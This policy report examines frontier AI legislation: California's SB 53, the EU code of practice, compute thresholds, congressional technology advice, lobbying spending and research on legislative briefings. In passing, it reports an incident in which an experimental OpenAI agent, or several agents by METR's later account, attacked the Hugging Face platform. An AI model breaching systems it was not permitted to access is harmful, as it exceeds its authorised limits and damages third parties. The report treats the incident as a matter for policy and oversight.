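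The code makes the act's deadline for reporting incidents more specific. The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a company's lawyers could interpret very loosely. The code allows two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a security breach even if nobody gets hurt, so a company that had signed the code might have to report such a theft to the EU but not to California.

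The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the act protested. In the final code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This made the code easier to apply, but it also moved a political decision about which harms matter most from elected legislators to a group of experts.

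### A report without recommendations

Both California's legislators and its working group relied on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and that Bengio also leads. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition, which describes the evidence and the disagreements among researchers but recommends no policies. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore accept it as a summary of the facts.

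The committee's analyses of SB 53 take from the report a definition of artificial general intelligence, a projection of how much computing future models will use, and a division of the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Legislators chose to cover extreme cases of the first two in the law and leave out the third.

The July analysis summarises the critics who think the evidence is too thin for regulation, and answers them with the report's passage on the "evidence dilemma". That passage gives roughly equal weight to the dangers of acting early and of waiting, but the analysis uses it as a reason to act. Opponents of SB 53 could have quoted only the passage's first sentence to argue the opposite.

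Bengio's several roles could also weaken the report's authority, since he publicly supported SB 1047 and helped write the European code. These roles don't make the science wrong, and having 100 co-authors limits the influence of one person's views. But an adviser who cites the report to a sceptical legislator should disclose the roles before someone else raises them.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

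SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For most language models, researchers estimate this figure with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below California's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. Both versions would easily exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

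The details of the definition matter as much as the number. The law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It applies to anyone who has started training such a model, so a developer knows about its duties before the model exists. It also counts total operations, although both committee analyses at one point describe the figure as operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed. If those two words had reached the statute, it would have covered nobody, because no company has a machine anywhere near fast enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a second.

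SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates. A smaller developer that passes the computing threshold must report incidents but only has to publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date and intended uses. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would have only these lighter duties, however capable its models were.

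The committee justified the revenue test by citing experts who had advised against tests of that kind. The working group had warned that computing power alone is an imperfect measure and works best as "an initial filter" for finding companies that deserve a closer look. The committee quoted this advice in July and responded by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal. But in the same report, the working group advised against ordinary company-level tests because a small firm can build a dangerous model.

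A computing threshold becomes outdated in two ways. California's threshold, like the FRONTIER Act's, will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for the same abilities halves every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 will need about an eighth of that in 2028 and will fall outside the law. The largest companies also keep using more computing power. The International AI Safety Report projected that some models in 2030 would use about 100 times as much as those of 2026, so models that are ordinary by then may fall under the law.

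Bommasani and colleagues describe three alternatives to measuring cost: the size of the company, the model's abilities and its number of users. Tests of ability come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they can't be run until the model exists, so a company can't know in advance which duties to prepare for. The EU lets regulators consider other evidence, including test results and user numbers, and a scientific panel can alert them to a model below the threshold. In California, the legislature has to pass another bill to cover such a model.

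### How to comment on a draft

Drafters can do much more with comments that identify the faulty wording and explain what will go wrong than with the usual statements of support or opposition. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) took this approach to a framework for federal law that OpenAI had published 16 days earlier, asking what each provision would need to work. The table puts four of her points into a form that a legislative aide could use.

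| Wording or provision | What could go wrong | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe risk" | The duties to test, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all use the term, but nothing defines it | Define it once, with a number of deaths or an amount of damage |
| Companies may make "appropriate redactions" | The company decides what to hide, and nobody can check | File a complete copy with a regulator, who settles disputes |
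| The government must test a model before release, but the company may go ahead if the testers miss a deadline | An understaffed agency would let every model through | Extend the deadline when the testers give a reason, and fund enough of them |
| Federal law replaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | State laws could disappear years before the federal tests exist | Delay the replacement until the federal rules are working |

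The last fix is the most useful because it could make an argument about preemption easier to settle. States would keep their own rules until a national rule took effect, which addresses their fear of having no rule while still giving companies that want a single national rule what they asked for.

SB 53 partly solves the second problem. A developer must describe what it has redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But because the developer holds that version, an official has to suspect a problem before asking to see it.

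Opponents of a bill can comment just as precisely. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for a sentence saying that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unconnected party has substantially changed. They quoted the working group's report to support several of their points. Expert advice is often used this way, since nearly everyone can find something in a long report that supports their position.

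### Stating the minimum

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter setting out the minimum they would accept in a federal law. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards instead of letting companies write their own. They also wanted mandatory independent testing and auditing, and a federal law that states could add to. They wrote that whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots were important but not part of the minimum.

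In the letter, the groups told senators which concessions would lose their support and which would not. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies, which conservatives tend to trust more, so a Republican could not easily dismiss the list as partisan. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, also signed.

The letter is much less useful as drafting advice. It doesn't specify which models the standards should cover, which agency should write them or what the penalties should be. A senator could satisfy it with a bill that applied to two companies and fined them a few thousand dollars. The groups probably couldn't have agreed on more detail, and reporters were already describing the window as nearly shut the day the letter came.

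SB 53 would fail this test, because companies write their own frameworks and nobody has to audit them. Yet Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both signed the letter, had sponsored SB 53 a year earlier. They may have wanted more in 2026 because the summer's incidents had strengthened their case, or because a federal law could displace the state laws they had won. Either reason is sensible, but a negotiator who knows this history will suspect that the groups would accept less than the minimum they ask for.

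### Did companies weaken the texts?

The best evidence that companies weakened SB 53 is the legislative committee's September analysis, which says that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include the removal of audits, smaller penalties and the loss of protection for contractors. The registered opponents were mostly business and technology associations.

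However, the analysis doesn't identify who asked for each change, and one change doesn't match what business groups had argued for. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million exempted more companies, but the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had opposed any such threshold, saying it ignored dangerous models from small firms such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This was a fair point, though a bill that covered every small developer would have had many more opponents.

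Trade groups answer that they were correcting bad drafting. In their view, a $1 million fine for a paperwork mistake punishes honest firms, and detailed disclosures could help hackers. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It admitted that SB 53 would mostly require what it and other leading developers already did, but said that without a law, competition could tempt them to stop. That is a good reason to have the law, even though it required little that was new in 2025.

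OpenAI's record is less clear. Lehane writes that the company "has supported" SB 53, but the committee did not list it among the bill's supporters on 11 September 2025, two days before the final vote. If OpenAI's support came later, it had no effect on the bill's wording.

Europe had a similar argument in April 2025, when Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI developers had attended special workshops with the code's drafters while most other participants had far less access. Companies can reply that only they know whether a test is practical. They also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying that it went well beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

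Wiener had to think about Newsom as well as the companies. He had already lost one strict bill to a veto, and he preferred a weaker law to a second defeat. But nobody has shown that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over audits that didn't begin until 2030. The year after SB 53 passed, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring yearly audits, and OpenAI supported it.

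## Permanent advisers, and the interests behind the advice

California's working group took about nine months to produce its report. Congress may not get that long, because the September 2026 window lasted a week at most. That is too short to hire experts and commission a study, so a legislature that wants independent advice during a window has to arrange it beforehand, as Congress once did through an agency for this purpose.

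### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge scientific programmes on the word of the people who ran them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". A committee that relies on OpenAI to explain how well a new OpenAI model can hack has much the same problem.

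Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. Ordinary members could not, which may be why some critics thought OTA served only a narrow part of Congress.

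A board of six senators and six representatives oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. Each party held half the seats from each chamber, so neither could outvote the other. OTA's director sat on the board without a vote. OTA's reports compared possible policies but did not recommend one.

OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 during the agency's last decade, but OTA also used many contractors. It produced about 750 publications, or roughly 33 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

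Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and the next year Congress stopped funding OTA. They argued mainly that other bodies already did the same work or could do it. Critics also called the reports expensive, slow and sometimes biased, and some Republicans still resented OTA's sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan. The evenly split board probably made the reports fairer, but that didn't persuade the new majority to keep funding OTA.

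The complaint about speed matters most for AI, because a full assessment could easily take more than a year. But whether an AI law works depends on many questions that change slowly, such as how to keep auditors independent or which incidents a company must report. An office that had studied incident reporting in 2024 could have told Lieu's staff in 2026 that their AI Kill Switch Act might not cover an attack that began inside a test.

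Congress never repealed the law that set up OTA, so it could revive the agency by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, according to Transformer, though Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Congress sets its own budget every year, so supporters have a regular chance to try again.

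The old law lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which requires at least one member from each party, so the board could demand a developer's test records. But the law also forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so unless Congress changed that, a revived OTA would probably have to hire outsiders to test a frontier model.

### What Congress, Germany and Britain have now

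The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of OTA's work. It produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. Transformer reports that the team now has more than 100 staff. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

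Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration finished a study of the scientific advice available to Congress. It recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a small office with a science adviser for Congress. It did not assess whether to revive OTA. According to the American Institute of Physics, people interviewed for the study wanted a "standing roster of experts" instead of each office's own contact list. Such a roster would be very cheap, and during a policy window it might be more useful than another long report. It should also include who pays each expert.

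Germany's parliament has had its own technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it, and the parliament's research committee chooses the subjects, usually with the agreement of all the party groups. Transformer credits the office with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, published within six months of ChatGPT's launch. A permanent office can work quickly because its staff are already in place. But the most important rules for AI in Germany come from the European Union, so the study could only inform Germany's contribution to them.

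Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with charitable funding, and Parliament later took over the cost. POST is best known for briefing notes of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of the notes. An MP with three to five staff is far more likely to read four pages than two hundred. However, a committee can't learn from a short summary of existing research whether a particular clause will work.

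| Office | Who chooses the subjects | What it produces | Main limit for AI bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972 to 1995 | Committee chairs, a board split evenly between the parties, and the director | Long assessments and shorter papers | Slow, and barred from running its own tests |
| GAO's technology team | Mostly Congress, through requests and legal mandates | Technology assessments and advice | Shares an agency whose main job is auditing |
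| Germany's office | The parliament's research committee | Studies of new technologies | Much of the relevant law is European |
| POST | A board of parliamentarians and outside experts | Short briefing notes | Little room for detail on legal wording |

### Technical staff in the executive

The people who test frontier models for governments mostly work for ministers and presidents. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the government's technology department, which is allowed to pay the institute's staff more than normal civil service limits because the institute competes with AI companies for the same people. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes CAISI's job as writing evaluation guidelines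 for federal agencies and working with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release.

Both institutes know things that a parliamentary office could hardly learn for itself. But legislators also need advice on whether the executive is doing its job. When Congress debated OTA in 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, who presented most proposals for new technology and then testified for them. Today a CAISI scientist can explain a test result to a senator, but would find it much harder to say that the country needs a law the president has called unnecessary.

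Secrecy makes this worse. Under Executive Order 14409, the government uses a classified benchmark to assess the hacking skills of frontier models whose developers agree to testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to write the benchmark, and its director alone decides which models meet it. One of the Federation's fellows points out in a memo that nobody outside would catch a mistake. The fellow proposes giving the testing to federally funded research centres run by universities and nonprofits, which might cost $30–75 million in the first year, though the NSA's director would still decide which models meet the benchmark.

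This would be an improvement, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work and AI companies don't pay them. But the Defense Department would pay them and assign the work, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the developers. Congress would therefore still need someone of its own who could read the classified reports and question them.

### The House caucus and the select committee

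The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched in November 2026, is a much lighter way for members to prepare. It has three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26. Co-chair Nathaniel Moran is also a Republican. The members disagree about a lot. Greg Casar wants to pause advanced AI development, while Obernolte has spent much of the year trying to write rules that companies could accept.

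Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists the caucus's plans to support bills, connect offices with outside experts, campaign publicly for AI safety, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. After a serious incident, the caucus plans to bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff.

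A caucus briefing held the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face would have told members about only a single agent. METR corrected that account five weeks later. The caucus's launch announcement, published almost three months after METR's correction, still says that "an experimental OpenAI agent" breached the platform. First reports of an incident are often wrong and hard to correct, so the caucus should schedule a follow-up to every incident briefing.

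House caucuses have no budget or staff of their own, so members lend their aides' time. A company that wants to avoid awkward questions can decline an invitation, as Altman declined Hawley's, and a caucus cannot subpoena it.

The Senate could give staff and subpoena powers to the select committee that Hickenlooper wants. The committee would also help with packages like Obernolte and Trahan's, which fall under many committees at once. But senior members of both parties have an interest in keeping their own committees' authority. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press that he would "want to see the specifics", and Sanders did not endorse the idea either, according to WFTV.

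In October Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined to rule out a House select panel. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one, Lau and colleagues report. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not taken a position, but his spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he may prefer the existing committees.

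One possible compromise is an AI committee modeled on the House's select committee on China, which was created in 2023 and can investigate and hold hearings but must leave bills to other committees. Such a committee would threaten the chairs less and could keep a technical staff together between policy windows. But it would not get bills to the floor any faster, and the FRONTIER Act stalled on the way there.

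### Fellows and who pays them

Fellowships bring technical people into Congress without Congress paying for them. TechCongress, funded by charitable foundations, has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher and early fellow, went to Senator Ron Wyden's office and stayed on as an adviser. The Horizon fellowship sends experts on new technologies to federal agencies as well as Congress.

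Other programmes train people who stay in their existing jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration, because Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. The Federation of American Scientists teaches its fellows to write detailed proposals like the memo on NSA testing. More than 3,700 people applied to its fellowship in 2026, so Congress's shortage of experts is not due to a lack of willing candidates.

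Critics say that whoever pays for fellows can influence which ideas reach lawmakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics said that the funder's interest in extinction risk would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, and that strict licensing would help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

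Defenders reply that a fellow takes instructions from the host office, not the funder, and that the office can ignore the advice. This is a fair answer to the charge that funders dictate policy, but a weaker one to the charge that they influence who is selected. A funder worried about extinction will tend to support programmes that attract people who share the worry, and a company may prefer programmes whose graduates it might later hire. Either preference can affect the advice an office hears, even if nobody gives an order.

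Company money seems a more serious problem than foundation money, because companies profit directly from weak or convenient rules, while a foundation usually gains nothing if its view prevails. But a foundation can still be wrong, and voters can't remove it. Kosar broadly welcomes privately funded fellows, especially if they stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". One reason is that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. Until Congress pays for these staff itself, each office could at least publish who funds its fellows and keep them off bills that directly affect a company funding them.

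### What the companies spend

Federal law requires organisations to report their lobbying spending once it exceeds a certain amount. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in fees for AI-related work in 2025. Congress could run a new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for less than that, even on Graves's estimate.

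Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives $1.97 million and $1.2 million for the second quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.11 million and $1.53 million for the third. Their combined spending over the nine months was about $9.4 million. Older companies still spend much more in a single quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

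*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. Infobae adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million, a figure that is easier to check. It attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those methods do make Nvidia hard to compare with the other two, but they don't obviously explain why two sums for the same companies differ by $1.7 million. Meta's and Nvidia's totals cover many subjects besides AI safety.

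The number of lobbyists may be a better measure of access. Fortune (2026) counts 307 working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. The GAO's technology team, which covers every technology, has roughly a third as many people.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory safety rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's third-quarter filing reported lobbying on chip exports, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's covered security tests, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when rivals share information. Rivals may need that protection to warn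 one another about a dangerous flaw, but they could also misuse it to limit competition.

Lobbying reports also leave out campaign spending, which is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised about $100 million. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress this summer. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* raises the same concern about a five-member House Democratic commission on AI, whose members have received a lot of money from AI investors, executives and political committees. Four of the five have since joined the new safety caucus.

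One of those four is Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, so the donations didn't determine his position. Nvidia's lobbyists also failed to stop party leaders from backing chip restrictions this autumn. Money buys a company repeated chances to make its case, a large advantage when most legislators know little about the subject, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

### When a charity is lobbying

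Many of the groups that brief lawmakers on AI safety are charities, and American tax law limits how much they can lobby. A charity lobbies when it gives a legislator or an aide its view on specific legislation, including a proposal not yet introduced. It also lobbies when it publicly takes a view on a bill and urges people to contact their legislators about it. Explaining a technology without taking a view on a bill doesn't count as lobbying, nor does commenting on an agency's draft rule. A full and fair analysis can reach a conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying, as long as it doesn't urge readers to act on it.

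Lobbying can't be a substantial part of a charity's activities. A charity may choose a fixed scale instead of this vague test, which lets a charity that spends $2 million a year use $250,000 of it for lobbying. The scale allows even the largest charities no more than $1 million of lobbying a year, a limit that companies don't face.

If the two researchers work for a charity, they are lobbying when they ask an aide to keep a clause in the FRONTIER Act, but not when they only explain how many agents attacked Hugging Face. A committee can also ask a charity for technical advice in writing. The answer doesn't count towards the charity's lobbying limit even if it takes a position, so committee staff who want an expert's honest opinion of a draft should ask by letter.

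### Honest brokers and advocates

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, draws a distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007) that is more useful than the legal one for deciding how far to trust an adviser. An advocate argues for one option or a narrow set of them. An honest broker widens the set and explains what each option would probably do, leaving the choice to the official. Pielke also describes the science arbiter, who has a more limited role, answering factual questions without commenting on policy.

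He doesn't think advocacy is wrong, since democracies depend on it. He mainly objects to experts who claim to report only the science while steering officials towards the policy they prefer. An example is the claim "Our tests show that Congress must require audits." The tests might show that a company missed a danger, but they can't show that Congress must require audits, because someone still has to weigh the cost of audits against other remedies.

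An engineer at an AI company who briefs an aide on a bill may know more about the company's model than anyone outside it, and she can be a good source of facts. But her employer decides what she may disclose, and the bill may affect the value of her shares. If the aide asks what else Congress could do, the engineer will probably list options the company could accept, perhaps sincerely, because those are the ones she has heard people discuss at work. Hammond makes a similar point about Nvidia, whose experts know a lot about chips and whose revenue depends on the rules for selling them.

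ControlAI is openly an advocate, so officials know what it wants and can more easily discount or check its arguments. The danger is that an aide who hears only from ControlAI could learn a lot about prohibiting superintelligence and little about less demanding measures, such as a duty to report incidents. The obvious remedy is to also invite a group with different aims.

An independent evaluator such as METR comes closest to being a science arbiter. METR gave up a chance at publicity when it said that none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust. But its president also engaged in advocacy by asking senators to make companies publish more about incidents, and more disclosure would make METR's own work easier. METR also depends on companies for access. To act as an honest broker on the FRONTIER Act, it would have to present the case for remedies that need no evaluators, such as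 Hawley's plan to make developers liable for damage.

| Adviser | What the adviser knows best | Interest to keep in mind | A question worth asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | How the model behaves and what a rule would cost | Salary, shares and the employer's permission to speak | What would your company oppose, and who thinks it is wrong? |
| Campaign group | The case for its own proposal | Winning the campaign and keeping its donors | What is the best measure you are not asking for? |
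| Independent evaluator | What the tests found and how reliable they are | Access to models, and demand for testing | What could Congress do that needs no testing? |

Few individuals can answer the questions in the last column well, and Pielke thought that honest brokering usually takes a group of people with different views, giving OTA as an example. Kosar similarly asks for "a broker who can balance and help legislators understand what they're not being told".

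It is hard to choose neutrally which options to list. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, for example, looks like a normal policy if it is included and a fringe one if it is left out. An evenly split board only partly solves this, because the two parties can agree to ignore the same idea. But officials can see a published list and ask what is missing, which is harder with advice from 307 lobbyists in separate private meetings.

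Brokers and advocates are also useful at different times. Four working days before a recess, a senator has little use for six more options and needs someone to defend a particular clause. Brokers have to do their work earlier, while members can still change their minds about what kind of law they want.

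## What studies show about the effect of briefings

Advisers usually judge a briefing by how the meeting went or by what the official did next. ControlAI reported in 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers it had met backed its campaign, but nobody knows how many would have backed it anyway. Researchers can answer that question by picking at random which officials get a briefing and then comparing what the two groups do, since the groups should otherwise be much alike.

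The effect that studies find depends on what the researchers measure. Attention means that an official opens the email or comes to the meeting. Belief is what the official thinks is true. A public position is a commitment on the record, such as a vote, a statement or formally signing a bill as a cosponsor. Adopted policy is what the government ends up doing. A briefing can affect one of these without affecting the next. The Senate's Insight Forums, for example, got plenty of attention but led to no broad AI law.

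### Attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to AI safety briefings. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices got a story, some got expert information, and the rest got only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links, and sign-ups and attendance for a webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Engagement did not differ between emails that presented AI as an ethical issue and those that presented it as technological competition.

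These are relative increases, so they may be small in absolute terms. If three offices in 100 had responded to the background email, a 34 per cent rise would bring that to about four. The study also predates ChatGPT by about a year. It took place in late 2021, according to an extract that The Living Library republished, and an email about AI has far more competition now.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that legislators engaged much more when their legislature had more staff and resources, or when their state had not yet passed an AI law. Mass emails may therefore mostly reach the offices that already have the most support.

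Someone who clicks on a story may not agree with it, and a story that gets attention can still reduce support for the policy it promotes. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 House offices to meet local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four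 times more often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

Kalla and Broockman note that offices might have taken the word "donor" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. If so, a research nonprofit with no donors to mention still can't send that signal. The experiment doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, but it may help explain why Akash Wasil, who had no donors to bring, mostly met junior aides.

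### Belief

In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take part in a set of survey experiments, and 954 did. In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied or dissatisfied with each of two schools and had to say which school did better. Answering correctly meant calculating the satisfaction rates, which were 84 and 75 per cent. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no difference.

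Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private, a contentious distinction in Danish politics. Across this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, councillors whose views fitted the numbers were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 per cent for those whose views clashed most with them. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

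More evidence didn't reduce councillors' bias towards conclusions they liked. When researchers showed them five sets of figures instead of one, all favouring the private provider, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked that result and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because the first group answered correctly more often. The gap also grew when the figures favoured the public provider, but that increase could have been due to chance. The councillors knew that the figures were invented, and they might take more care over a real decision. But *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that this bias is harder to correct in politicians than in the general public.

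*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then learned what a real study had found. On average they moved their estimates towards the finding, and they gave more weight to larger studies. They were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. However, about a quarter didn't change their estimates, and the researchers measured the change only minutes after the officials learned the finding.

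The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for their contrasting results is that the Danish councillors already had a side to defend. Lawmakers in the United States may be starting to take sides on AI policy too. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how partisanship takes hold on a subject that first looked bipartisan. A survey can't show what a briefing would do, and nobody seems to have published a newer experiment on briefing legislators about AI. But Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so some Republican aides may now hear METR's findings as an argument for the other party. This is a good reason to brief them before their party settles on a position.

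### Public positions

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports the best test of briefings themselves, conducted for a bipartisan caucus on veterans' issues in a Southern state legislature. The caucus's staffer briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16 real ones. Every legislator agreed to a meeting.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1 per cent of the others. After allowing for differences between bills and between legislators, the gain was 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. This is a large effect for one short meeting, but the bills were uncontroversial, and only one received any votes against it.

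That bill had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators who had heard about the bill in a briefing were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The difference in cosponsorship could easily be due to chance, and Zelizer singled out the bill after seeing what happened to it. Still, the result suggests that the briefings informed legislators as well as winning support.

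The gain came almost entirely from legislators who often supported the same sponsor's other bills. At an average level of agreement with the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, while at low levels it made little difference. A briefer on AI should therefore expect to recruit likely supporters and rarely convert opponents. For the same reason, a Republican sponsor could make briefings of Republicans much more effective.

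Information from outsiders had less effect. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) repeated the experiment in the same legislature a year later, with in-person briefings from either the caucus staffer or a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and knew many legislators. Both gave the same information. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points after adjustment for the bills involved, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect. Three more experiments each covered about 200 legislators in a Northeastern state. Lobbyists for colleges sent information on education funding and asked for supportive tweets, randomising either which programme the information covered or whether a legislator received it. The information had no detectable effect either, though in the last experiment nobody in either group tweeted.

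Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. That is plausible, but the face-to-face comparison involved only one staffer and one lobbyist. The same staffer had also given the briefings the year before, and Zelizer says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he gave those briefings himself. The successful staffer was therefore apparently Zelizer, one of the researchers, who may simply have been better at explaining bills.

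If the conclusion is right, ControlAI is in roughly the same position as the campaigner. Technical researchers might then do better to supply material to a congressional aide who could give briefings for the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Camp and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have done so. In the other, lobbying legislative aides worked when the lobbyist took them to dinner but not when they talked in the capitol building.

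Information about voters' opinions can also influence lawmakers. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. This is unusually strong evidence because it concerns actual votes, but the legislators received information about what voters thought, not about whether the proposals were good. An adviser on AI could likewise give members of Congress polls of their own districts, which are more informative to them than national polls, but the results could also show that voters there don't care about AI safety.

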